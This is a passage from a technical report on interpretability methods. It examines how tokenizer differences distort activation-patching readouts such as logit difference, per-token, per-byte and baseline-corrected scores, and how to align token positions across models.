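| Corrupted | −0.41 | −1.79 | −2.20 |
| Patch that restores Martin | −0.13 | −1.25 | −1.39 |
| Patch that promotes Maria | 0.00 | −2.20 | −2.20 |

The researcher should divide both parts by the same number, the difference between the clean and corrupted whole-answer margins, to keep them comparable. The patch that restores Martin then recovers 15 per cent through the first piece and 30 per cent through the remainder, for a total of 45 per cent. The patch that promotes Maria recovers 23 per cent through the first piece and minus 23 per cent through the remainder. Opposite changes like these are a sign that a patch has promoted a different word with the same beginning.

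The parts also help diagnose the problem with the last prompt position. If late-layer patches change the first-piece term but leave the remainder at its corrupted value, the patch isn't reaching the later pieces, and the researcher should patch the answer positions as well.

Only the total is suitable for comparing models. In model A, the whole margin is in the first-piece term, so a claim like "most of the effect is in the first piece" would reflect the tokenizer.

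### When the answer also begins a longer word

Even when every token is scored, the score for " Mark" may include the probability of "Markus". The sum gives the probability that the model writes the answer's tokens, whether or not it stops there.

Because most tokenizers attach the space to the beginning of a word, nothing in the last token of " Peter" shows that the name is complete. That becomes clear only when the next token starts a new word. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correction. Let e(text) be the probability that the token after the text starts a new word or ends the sequence. Then

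P(word | prompt) = P(tokens of the word | prompt) × e(prompt + word) / e(prompt)

The numerator removes the cases in which the word goes on, as Peter does in Peterson. The denominator makes the same adjustment for the last word of the prompt, which might also have gone on. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two answers to the same prompt:

corrected margin = S(a) − S(b) + log e(prompt + a) − log e(prompt + b)

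Suppose that 0.05 of the probability of "anything else" in the running example belongs to Peterson, which model B writes as " Peter" and "son". The token " Peter" then has a probability of 0.35, and the uncorrected margin for Martin against Peter is ln(0.20/0.35) = −0.56. The probability that the name ends after " Peter" is 0.30/0.35, or 86 per cent. If Martin is never continued into a longer name, the correction adds 0.15 and brings the margin back to −0.41. If model A has a single token for Peterson, its margin needs no correction, so the two models would again appear to differ if model B's margin were left uncorrected.

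Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, independently reached the same correction. They also prove that the uncorrected values can't be word probabilities. If a model is certain to write one token and then certain to continue the word with another, multiplying the token probabilities gives a probability of 1 to both the short word (the first token alone) and the long word (both tokens), so the total for all words is at least 2.

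Their example is the sentence "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so without the correction "matron" can never be more likely than "mat", even though "I was a mat in France" is much stranger. After " mat", the token "ron" is very likely, which leaves little probability for " in". The low probability that should count against "mat" is therefore counted against the next word, "in".

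The correction takes little extra computation. The researcher gets the ending probability by adding up the probabilities of all word-starting tokens at the answer's last position, which the same run already provides. The main decision is which tokens to include, and Pimentel and Meister point out that this depends on what the researcher counts as a word. Tokens with a leading space clearly belong, and for most answers punctuation does too, since "Peter," and "Peter." are both complete. A patch can also change the ending probability, so the researcher has to compute it separately in each run.

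Both papers tested the correction on models of human reading, not on patching. Pimentel and Meister found that correcting two earlier analyses changed the measured values significantly but not the conclusions. Oh and Schuler found that the correction reduced the estimated effects for one type of misleading sentence. They expect the largest changes where a space is unlikely after the word, for instance because a comma is likely there instead, and in models that predict word boundaries poorly. For complete names in ordinary sentences, the correction will usually be small, but it could matter a lot in a dataset with many pairs like Peter and Peterson.

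The denominator can matter when a readout compares one answer's probability between the clean and corrupted prompts, because the two runs have different denominators, which don't cancel. A recovery fraction computed from margins avoids this problem because each margin compares two answers within one run.

The published score in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* has no term for the end of a number, so if a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the score for 5 also includes 50 to 59. This can affect only the one-digit values in a set that ran from 2 to 55. Where the model is supposed to return only the answer, including the end-of-reply token in both scores would remove the problem.

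### Other token sequences for the same answer

The whole-answer log-probability normally uses the canonical tokenization, the sequence the tokenizer produces for the text, and leaves out the probability of alternatives such as " Ma" followed by "rtin".

The number of alternative tokenizations grows very quickly with the length of the text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) counts 78 ways to write "Hello, world" in GPT-2's tokens, though almost all the probability belongs to the canonical one. That concentration agrees with the small effect that Chirkova and colleagues found for most texts.

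But small amounts can add up over a long text. Vieira and colleagues tested four models on the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set and found that counting all tokenizations gave the text a significantly higher probability than counting only the canonical one. This was partly because the most likely tokenization often wasn't the canonical one. A name of two or three tokens leaves far less room for such differences. Scoring only the canonical tokenization is riskier for long answers, code and unusual formatting, and also after a strong intervention, because a damaged model may no longer split text the way its tokenizer does.

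### Exact conversion to characters or bytes

A more thorough solution is to compute the probability of the answer's characters directly. This also solves the prompt-boundary problem described earlier, because the result doesn't depend on one particular token sequence. Two recent methods do this without retraining the model.

Both rely on the same idea. The probability that a text begins with certain characters is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that cover those characters, where only the last token may run past the end. For " Mart", model B's sequences would include " Mar" followed by "tin", "tha" or "t", while model A's would include the single token " Martin". The two lists have little in common, but both totals measure the probability that the next characters are " Mart".

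*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* finds the covering sequences by working backwards from the end of the text.

1. Choose a place in the text where the last token might begin.
2. Find every token in the vocabulary that starts with the characters from there to the end. The token may be longer than the remaining text.
3. Encode everything before that place with the ordinary tokenizer, and add each of the tokens found in step 2.
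4. Discard any combination that the tokenizer would not itself produce for those characters.
5. Run the model to get the probability of each remaining sequence.
6. Repeat for every other possible starting place, and add up all the probabilities.

For a text of n bytes and a vocabulary whose longest token has ℓ bytes, this takes at most n × ℓ runs of the model. For the seven bytes of " Martin" and a longest token of 16 bytes, the limit would be 112 runs. The actual number is usually far lower, because the encoding for one starting position often contains the encodings needed for others, and a single run gives the probability of every next token. Extending the text byte by byte takes even less computation, because the method can reuse the sequences it has already found.

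Step 4 assumes that the model gives no probability to sequences that its tokenizer never produces. This would be true of a perfectly trained model, but a real model gives these sequences a little probability, so the method is only approximate in practice.

Vieira and colleagues include the non-canonical sequences. Their algorithm goes through the text one character at a time and keeps every partial sequence that still matches. In GPT-2, 36,608 sequences cover the characters "Hello, worl", although the one that ends in " world" holds 98 per cent of the probability. To limit the list, the practical version keeps only the K most probable groups of sequences at each step. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, and its result is exact if K is large enough. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4, the error fell little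 after K reached about 8.

Neither method handles word endings automatically. The string " Peter" also begins " Peterson", so the researcher has to add up the probabilities of " Peter" followed by each character that can end a word, such as a space or a full stop.

Most patching experiments probably don't need byte-level scores. An experiment may patch hundreds of components on hundreds of prompts, and every covering sequence would need its own patched run. The conversion also changes little on ordinary prompts. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* reports identical token-level and byte-level scores for Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 6B on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, and a change from 45.4 to 45.7 per cent for Llama 2 7B. The largest drop for Llama 2 was on a test of mathematical word problems, from 15.1 to 12.5 per cent. These accuracies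 can stay the same while margins shift, so a reasonable compromise is to use the canonical score throughout and compute the byte-level margin for a sample of prompts, including some patched runs. If the two differ by much less than the effects under study, the canonical score is good enough.

### Does the tokenizer still affect the result?

With these corrections, the readout measures the same quantity in every model, the probability of a given string of characters. In the running example, the readout is independent of the tokenizer by construction. A real model's readout may still depend on its tokenizer, because the model is trained with that tokenizer, which can influence what it learns.

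Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, call this effect tokenization bias. (*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* uses the same term for what this report calls the prompt-boundary problem.) They ask how much the probability of a string such as "hello" would change if the string had no token of its own. They prove that the effect is zero if training always produces a model that matches the distribution of the text exactly. The proof doesn't cover real models, which are imperfect, so the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment.

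Words that have their own token are more frequent than words that don't, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. Lesci and colleagues solve this with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just before and just after an arbitrary cutoff. Byte-pair encoding ranks tokens by adding them one at a time, and the developer stops at a chosen number, such as 32,000. Strings ranked just before the cutoff get their own token while those just after it remain split in two, but the two groups should otherwise be very similar.

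Lesci and colleagues trained their own tokenizers and Llama-style models because they needed to know which tokens would have been added to the vocabulary next. For about 5,000 strings around the cutoff, they averaged each string's log-probability over the contexts where it occurred. They then fitted a trend across the ranks and measured the jump at the cutoff.

In a model with 57 million non-embedding parameters, strings with their own token had a log-probability of about −7.72 at the cutoff, compared with −10.60 for split strings. This difference of 2.88 nats means a string was about 17 times as probable if it had its own token. With WordPiece instead of byte-pair encoding, the difference was 2.51 nats. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

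This is large compared with the margins in the running example. If Martin were 1 nat less likely in model B only because model B splits the name, the margin against Peter would be −1.41 instead of −0.41. Tokenization bias works in the opposite direction from the error in the first-token logit difference, which always favours an answer if it is the only one that splits. The two effects could partly cancel, so similar first-token readouts in two models are not evidence that either effect is absent.

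The results may not carry over directly to current model families. The models were small and trained on English, and the strings near the cutoff are rarer than the names that most patching studies use. The effect was much weaker at 340 million parameters than at 57 million, but hardly changed between 340 and 850 million. After an early drop, it grew over most of training, and it didn't shrink during training even in the largest models. So it would be unwise to assume that a model with 8 billion parameters is free of the effect.

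Unlike the first-token error, tokenization bias isn't a fault in the readout. If model B really gives Martin a lower probability, the margin should show it. Researchers can use the margins as they are to find which answer each model gives the higher probability, but if they want to attribute a difference between models to architecture or training data, they have to treat the tokenizer as another possible cause.

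The recovery fraction removes a penalty that is the same in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, so it should be less sensitive to tokenization bias than the margin itself. But the penalty may not stay constant. Lesci and colleagues found that log-probability varied far more across contexts for split strings than for strings with their own token. They didn't patch their models, so it is still unclear how much of that variation would affect a recovery fraction.

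### A test with models that differ only in their tokenizer

TokSuite, a set of 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizer, comes close to a real version of models A and B. A researcher could run one patching experiment on all 14 models with the same text and compute both the first-token logit difference and the whole-answer margin from the same patched runs. If the recovery fractions differed between models with the first readout but agreed with the second, the readout would be the cause. Any remaining differences would come from the tokenizer's effect on what the models learned or on where they compute the answer. Repeating the test with patches at all the answer positions would help separate these two effects.

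Such an experiment could also measure how often the readout changes a conclusion. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and the researcher could count the pairs in which the two readouts disagree about which model relies more on a given component. The count would not apply directly to Llama and Qwen, which also differ in architecture and training data. Those differences may be large enough that two models stay in the same order even when the readout is wrong. Recomputing published comparisons with both readouts would test them directly. The six-model CircuitKIT comparison and the Llama replication of *Competition of Mechanisms* would be good places to start, because both used a first-token readout on models with different tokenizers.

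## Normalized scores: per token, per byte, and relative to a baseline

The whole-answer margin uses the answers' log-probabilities without normalizing them. Many studies normalize them first, either to correct for length, because a long answer usually has a lower probability than a short one, or to put several models on one scale, because one model's margins may all be larger than another's. A normalization that does one doesn't necessarily do the other, and one common length correction brings back the dependence on the tokenizer that the whole-answer score had removed.

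### Dividing by tokens or by bytes

The per-token score divides the whole-answer log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer. The per-byte score divides it by the number of bytes. A space or an unaccented English letter is one byte, so " Martin" has seven bytes and " Peter" has six. Some studies divide by the number of characters instead. This gives the same result for plain English, but not for Russian, where a letter takes two bytes, or Chinese, where a character usually takes three.

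| Score | Martin in A | Martin in B | Peter in both | Difference in A | Difference in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.20 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Per token | −1.61 | −0.80 | −1.20 | −0.41 | +0.40 |
| Per byte | −0.230 | −0.230 | −0.201 | −0.029 | −0.029 |

Both models give Martin the same probability, but per-token scoring ranks Martin above Peter in model B. There it halves Martin's log-probability, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability, so Martin is scored as if its probability were 0.45 instead of 0.20. Rarer words gain more, so a two-token word with a probability of 0.0001 ties with a one-token word with a probability of 0.01.

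Per-byte scoring gives the same result in both models because the number of bytes depends only on the text. But it favours long words. If Martin had a probability of 0.28, it would score better per byte than Peter at 0.30, even though the model would be more likely to write Peter. A name as long as Christopher would tie with Peter at a probability of only 0.09.

The same contrast appears when researchers score models on long texts. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, consider untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. The per-token loss of such a model is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, so the model with the smallest vocabulary gets the best score although none has learned anything. Per-byte scores are fairer in one respect, because two models that assign the same probability to a text always get the same score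 on it.

Untrained models with different tokenizers still get different per-byte scores, because a tokenizer that has whole tokens for common words makes common text more probable even before training. On English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can simultaneously make untrained models tie, give equal predictions equal scores, and rate only the true distribution of the text as best. A readout for trained models mainly needs equal scores for equal predictions, so the differences between untrained models are not a serious objection to per-byte scoring.

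### Verbs that take one token or two

Per-token scoring can badly distort a comparison, as *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) shows. The study tested whether Pythia models choose the right verb form after a singular or plural subject, sometimes with another noun in between, as in "the athletes near the bike know". It followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten training runs for each size. For some verbs, the plural form, such as "admire", is one token and the singular form, "admires", is two.

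With whole-answer log-probabilities, the models at first preferred the plural form of these verbs, which is also more frequent, and eventually improved on every type of sentence. With per-token scores, they always preferred the singular form after the early stages of training, so they seemed to get every singular subject right and every plural subject wrong. Michaelov and Arnett conclude that the correction appears too strong. Both scores came from the same predictions, so the apparent failure was entirely due to the scoring.

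Per-token scores can still be better for other purposes. *SimCT* (2026) presents a method for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, when the two have different tokenizers. If the teacher's tokenizer splits "happy" into "hap" and "py" and the student's splits it into "ha", "pp" and "y", the method treats the whole word as one unit. It adds such units to the tokens that both models share and turns all the scores into one probability distribution. Raw log-probabilities would put units of several tokens at a disadvantage against single tokens, so the method averages each unit's log-probability over its tokens.

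In a test with Qwen2.5 as the teacher and Gemma 2 as the student, averaging over tokens worked better than raw or per-byte scores. This result, from one pair of models, is evidence about what helps a student learn, but it doesn't make the scores comparable. If both models gave "happy" a probability of 0.04, averaging would turn this into 0.20 for the teacher and 0.34 for the student, before the method normalizes over the list. A student may learn well despite this mismatch, but it would invalidate a comparison between the two models.

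### Subtracting a baseline

A third correction compares the answer's log-probability with its value after a neutral prompt:

baseline-corrected score = log P(a | prompt) − log P(a | neutral prompt)

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed a version of this for multiple-choice questions. They noted that a model spreads its probability over every way of wording an answer, while the question lists only one. When asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", leaving little for the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", even though the two are close in meaning. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the option read "U.S. of A."

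The baseline correction measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. A rare wording is unlikely with or without the question, so subtracting the baseline largely removes the effect of its rarity. It also removes much of the effect of length, because a long answer has a low probability after the neutral prompt too.

In the running example, suppose a neutral prompt gives Martin a probability of 0.02 and Peter 0.06 in both models. The corrected scores are ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 for Martin and ln(0.30/0.06) = 1.61 for Peter, a difference of +0.69 in both models. Peter is still the more likely answer, but the example's prompt makes Martin ten times as likely as the neutral prompt does, and Peter only five times. The corrected score therefore doesn't show which name the model would write.

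Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an answer's probability without any context varied wildly, so they used the end of the real prompt as the neutral prompt. For a question that ends in "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is "because". The same text then comes directly before the answer in both prompts, so the correction is unlikely to introduce a new prompt-boundary problem.

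The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on five question sets. The "Baseline alone" column shows how often the right option was the most likely one after the neutral prompt, without the question. Guessing would give 20 per cent on CommonsenseQA and about 25 per cent on the others.

| Questions | Baseline alone | Raw probability | Per token | Baseline-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
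| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction helped most on OpenBookQA, where the baseline alone did worse than guessing. It lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, where the baseline alone did much better than guessing. In those two sets, an option's wording is a clue to whether it is right, and subtracting the baseline removes that clue. But the correction can help even when the baseline beats guessing. On COPA, where each question has two options, the baseline alone reached 56 per cent, and the correction raised accuracy from 85.2 to 89.2 per cent.

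### Which correction works best on benchmarks

Later comparisons also found that the best correction depends on the task. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared raw, per-token, per-character and baseline-corrected scores for 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The baseline correction gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, while per-character scoring did so for all 15 on HellaSwag. Per-token scoring was best for at most one model on each of the ARC sets.

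Gu and colleagues responded by using one correction for each task across all models, which is safer than letting each study choose its own. Researchers also have to state which correction they used. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that reports often omit such details, even though they can change the scores and the ranking of models.

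Besides high accuracy, a score can be chosen for how well it tracks a model's progress during training. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such scores by testing 26 models with 2 billion parameters in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. A good score had to rise steadily during training, be clearly above chance, and rank the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next.

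Dividing by characters did slightly better than the alternatives, winning 55 per cent of its comparisons. The baseline correction won 66 per cent of comparisons on how clearly scores exceeded chance, but only 18 per cent on how steadily they rose. For three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the first figure fell to 17 per cent. Qian and colleagues didn't test per-token scores, and their small models differed only in training data, so their results don't show which correction works best across different tokenizers.

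### Length corrections in a patching experiment

A length correction matters much less in a patching experiment than in a benchmark, which has to rank options of different lengths. A patching experiment scores the same two answers in each of its three runs, so their lengths never change.

The baseline correction has no effect on the recovery fraction. The neutral prompt is not patched, so it contributes the same constant to the readout in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, and that constant cancels. The correction matters only if the researcher reports the readouts themselves or uses them to select prompts.

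Dividing by length changes how much each answer contributes to the margin unless both answers have the same length. The patch that restores Martin recovers 45 per cent of the whole-answer margin in both models. With per-token scores, it recovers 45 per cent in model A but 42 per cent in model B, because changes in Martin's log-probability count for half as much in model B. With per-byte scores, it recovers about 45 per cent in both. These differences are small, but they would be larger for words that take four or five tokens.

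Length correction also changes the units, so a threshold such as Datta and colleagues' minimum gap of 0.5 no longer applies. In the running example, the clean and corrupted margins differ by 1.79, but the per-byte scores differ by only 0.27. A researcher who switched to per-byte scores and kept the old threshold would discard the pair.

### Recovery, candidate-normalized probability and plain probability

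Putting models on one scale is a separate problem from length. Besides the recovery fraction, researchers use two kinds of probability. Plain probability is the probability of one answer among everything the model could write. Candidate-normalized probability is its share of the probability of a fixed list of answers:

candidate-normalized probability of a = P(a) / sum of P over all candidates

Martin's share against Peter is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.40 in both models. The inputs must be whole-answer probabilities. First-token probabilities in model B would give 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, and per-token scores would also give 0.60. The candidate list must also be the same in every model, because adding Maria and Mark would lower Martin's share to 0.27.

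| Readout | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer margin | −0.41 | −2.20 | −1.39 | 45% |
| Candidate-normalized probability of Martin | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Plain probability of Martin | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |

The values in the table hold for both tokenizers, so all three readouts pass that test. But the recovery fraction depends on which readout it is computed from, so two studies could report 45 and 33 per cent for the same effect. With two candidates, the candidate-normalized probability contains the same information as the margin, compressed into the range from 0 to 1. A change in the margin from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while a change from 4 to 6 raises it only from 0.98 to just under 1. When a model already gives one candidate a probability near 1, a component that changes the margin may therefore seem to have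 almost no effect.

Another disadvantage of plain probability is that it reacts to changes unrelated to the choice between the candidates. If a patch halved the probabilities of both Martin and Peter in the corrupted run, the margin and the candidate-normalized probability would stay the same, but the plain probability of Martin would fall from 0.05 to 0.025, a recovery of minus 17 per cent.

Schaeffer and Koyejo separate the two kinds of change by splitting the negative log-probability of the right answer into two terms. The format term is the negative log of the probability that the model writes any of the candidates. The decision term is the negative log of the candidate-normalized probability, which is the probability of the right answer given that the model writes one of the candidates. A third term applies when an answer has several spellings. For Martin, the total of 1.61 is the sum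 of 0.69 for the format, from the joint probability of 0.50, and 0.92 for the decision, from the share of 0.40.

They computed both terms on four benchmarks for 49 models from two collections, TokSuite and TokEval, in which the tokenizer varies. When models differed in the log-probability they gave the right answer, most of the difference was in the format term. When the answer text was scored, the decision term accounted for 3 to 46 per cent of the difference. It also accounted for less than half when option letters were scored, but those results are weak evidence because all the models were at chance on letters. The results for answer text suggest that plain probability is much more sensitive to the tokenizer than candidate-normalized probability.

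Plain probability can still be useful within a controlled set of models, though that doesn't make it a fair basis for comparing models with different tokenizers. In Qian and colleagues' study, the plain probability of the right answer won 93 per cent of its comparisons with other measures for the small models and 63 per cent for the larger ones, while accuracy won 6 and 37 per cent respectively.

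### Small denominators in the recovery fraction

When the clean and corrupted readouts are close, the recovery fraction can turn a trivial change into a large percentage. If the margin is 0.30 in the clean run and 0.25 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises the corrupted margin to 0.35 recovers 200 per cent. If the clean margin were 4 higher than the corrupted one, the same change of 0.10 would recover 2.5 per cent. If the corrupted margin is higher than the clean one, the denominator is negative, and a patch that lowers the right answer's margin gets a positive recovery.

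A single prompt pair with a very small margin difference can distort the average recovery. Suppose a patch recovers 2 out of a difference of 4 in each of nine pairs, and raises the margin by 0.5 in a tenth pair whose difference is 0.05. The recovery is 50 per cent in each of the first nine pairs and 1,000 per cent in the last, so the mean is 145 per cent. Dividing the mean change by the mean difference gives 51 per cent, which is a much better summary.

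*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports results in this second way. The method gives more weight to pairs with large differences, so a few of those can dominate instead. Reporting the spread across pairs would reveal either problem. Discarding pairs with small differences also helps, if the researcher discards the same pairs for every model.

### Recoveries above 100 per cent

Recovery can also exceed 100 per cent when the denominator is not close to zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied methods that copy only part of an activation, such as one direction in the residual stream, and found that copying the part often changed the output more than copying the whole. They also showed that the effects of an activation's orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part recovers 150 per cent, the rest must contribute about −50 per cent.

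Some methods select for such parts. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer, and the usual training objective always rewards a larger effect. On a film-review sentiment task, the directions it found in the last layer of six small models recovered between 200 and 480 per cent of the difference. An objective that targeted the full difference instead brought recovery close to 100 per cent across fourteen models.

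A recovery of 300 per cent in one family and 200 per cent in another is therefore poor evidence that the first represents the concept more clearly. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend patching the whole activation at the same place and using its effect as the reference. This requires no training, so it separates what the network does from what the search method exploits.

### How probability and logit difference locate factual recall

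The choice of scale can change where a mechanism seems to be, even in one model with one tokenizer. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

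They also corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of replacing the subject. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 when measured by probability and 0.77 when measured by logit difference, so the two readouts disagreed about which position mattered more. An earlier study had used probability and noise to argue that models recall facts at the last subject token. The choice of readout also affected the pattern across positions in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

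These models are old, and the ratios may not carry over to current ones. But Zhang and Nanda also identified a weakness of probability that applies to any model because it follows from arithmetic. Some attention heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so patching them lowers that answer's score. In their indirect-object test on GPT-2 small, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of two known harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. When they used a stronger corruption that left the right name a probability of 0.0005, neither head stood out when measured by probability, but both still did when measured by logit difference.

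This matters for comparisons between families because the right answer's probability in the corrupted run differs between models. If that probability is 0.10 in one model and 0.001 in another, the same harmful component could be visible in the first but not the second. The whole-answer margin avoids this because a log-probability can keep falling even when the probability is close to zero.

### Gemma 2's cap on the final logits

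Some models change the scale of the logits themselves. Gemma 2 passes each final logit z through a cap before the softmax:

capped logit = 30 × tanh(z / 30)

The function leaves small logits almost unchanged and keeps all logits between −30 and 30. The further two logits are from zero, the more it shrinks the difference between them.

| Logits before the cap | Difference before | Difference after |
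|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 20 and 18 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| 30 and 28 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

Gemma 2's probabilities are computed from its capped logits, so these are the right input for log-probabilities and margins. Code that only multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix gets the uncapped logits, which would overstate how strongly the model prefers one answer. The same code would give the correct logit difference for Llama or Qwen.

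The cap also weakens one of the main arguments for the logit difference, which is that it ignores components that raise the logits of all names equally. In Gemma 2, a component that raised two names' logits from 5 and 3 to 20 and 18 before the cap would reduce the difference after it from 1.96 to 1.37. A patching experiment would count this as an effect on the choice between the names.

The recovery fraction cancels the compression only if the compression is equally strong in all three runs. Suppose the logits before the cap are 24 and 18 in the clean run, 12 and 18 in the corrupted run, and 18 and 18 in the patched run. The patch recovers 50 per cent of the difference before the cap and 55 per cent after it. An error of this size would rarely change a conclusion about one component, but it could reverse the ranking of two components with similar effects.

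Methods that attribute the logit difference to individual components need more care when logits are capped. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that with two fixed answers and uncapped logits, the direction in the last layer that changes the logit difference is almost the same for every prompt. The cap can compress the two logits by different factors, which vary from prompt to prompt, so there is no longer one fixed direction. A researcher can compute the attributions before the cap, where they still sum to the logit difference, and use the capped logits for the patching results. Comparing the capped and uncapped differences for each prompt would show how much the cap compresses them in that dataset.

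## Matching the positions of the same word under different tokenizers

A patching experiment usually measures where an effect occurs as well as how large it is. Researchers often show the result as a grid, with a row for each layer, a column for each token position and the recovery fraction in each cell. The whole-answer margin makes the recovery fractions comparable between models, but the columns still stand for tokens, and two tokenizers divide the same prompt differently.

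Model A splits the sentence "On Monday Martin, Maria and Mark met Peter" into 9 tokens, keeping every name whole, while model B splits it into 12. Position 7 is " Mark" in model A and "ia", the end of Maria, in model B. The word " met" is at position 8 in A and position 11 in B. Each split word shifts everything after it, and a start token that only one model adds shifts the whole prompt. Counting from the end also fails once it reaches a split word. " Peter" is last in both models, but the fourth token from the end is " and" in A and " Mar", the start of Mark, in B.

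*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in distillation. The same position number can correspond to different preceding text in the two models, so comparing their predictions position by position makes no sense. Both models receive the same bytes, however, so a stretch of bytes can serve as the common unit.

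### Shared byte boundaries

The most direct method looks for places in the text where both tokenizers end a token.

1. Encode the same text with both tokenizers and record the byte at which each token ends.
2. Keep the end points that appear in both lists. These are the shared boundaries.
3. Treat the text between two neighbouring shared boundaries as one unit.
4. Assign each token to the unit that contains it.

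The table applies this to " Martin met", which has 11 bytes.

| | Pieces of text | End points in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in model A | " Martin", " met" | 7, 11 |
| Tokens in model B | " Mar", "tin", " met" | 4, 7, 11 |
| Shared units | " Martin", " met" | 7, 11 |

No token can cross a shared boundary, so each token belongs to exactly one unit. The grid has one column for " Martin" in both models, although that column covers two tokens in model B. With more than two models, the researcher keeps only the boundaries that all of them share, so adding a model can merge units but never divide them.

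*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with UTF-8 bytes. Character positions also work for most English text, but a byte-level tokenizer can end a token partway through a Chinese character or an emoji, and a character position can't mark that place. Start tokens and other special tokens have no bytes of their own, so the researcher has to match them by their role. The end of the prompt is a token boundary in every model if the answer passes the joint-encoding check.

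A looser rule can pair activations that depend on different text. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) trained a linear map from one model's late activations to another's, then used the second model's output layer to generate text from the mapped activations. To get training pairs, they matched each of the second model's tokens to the earliest token from the other model that ends at the same place or later. If model B were the second model, this rule would pair " Mar" with " Martin", so the activation paired with " Mar" would depend on three letters that model B had not yet processed. In the opposite direction, the rule would correctly pair " Martin" with "tin".

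This may have affected their finding that, across 34 model pairs, the quality of the generated text correlated strongly with the share of tokens that matched exactly (r = 0.898). Similar tokenizers probably make the transfer easier, but they also produce fewer mismatched training pairs. Retraining the maps only on token boundaries that both tokenizers share would help separate the two explanations.

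### Greedy matching of decoded text

A second method compares the text of the tokens and needs no byte positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) developed it in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to train crosscoders. A crosscoder learns one set of features from the activations of two models, so it needs pairs of activations for the same text. The algorithm moves through both token sequences from left to right.

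1. Skip special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
2. Decode the current token of each model. If the texts match, pair the two activations and move on.
3. If they differ, add the next token to whichever side has the shorter text, and compare again.
4. When the texts match, pair the activations at the last token of each side, and continue after both.
5. If no match is possible, stop and keep the pairs found so far.

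In their example, one model tokenizes "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The algorithm first compares "1989" with "198", which don't match, so it adds "9" to the second model's text. The texts now match, and the algorithm pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9".

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to any number of models, to train one set of features for four models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The algorithm adds tokens to whichever model's text is shortest until all the texts match. Before each comparison, it removes differences in capitals, spacing and Unicode form. It stops trying to match a piece of text if any model needs more than 16 tokens to reach a match.

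| Study | Models | Texts | Fully aligned | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | 1,000 | 99.2% | Mostly chats, with curly quotation marks, arrows or box-drawing characters; two Korean texts |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3 8B version) | 1,000 | 99.1% | Mostly chats, with curly quotation marks or emoji; some Korean or Chinese |
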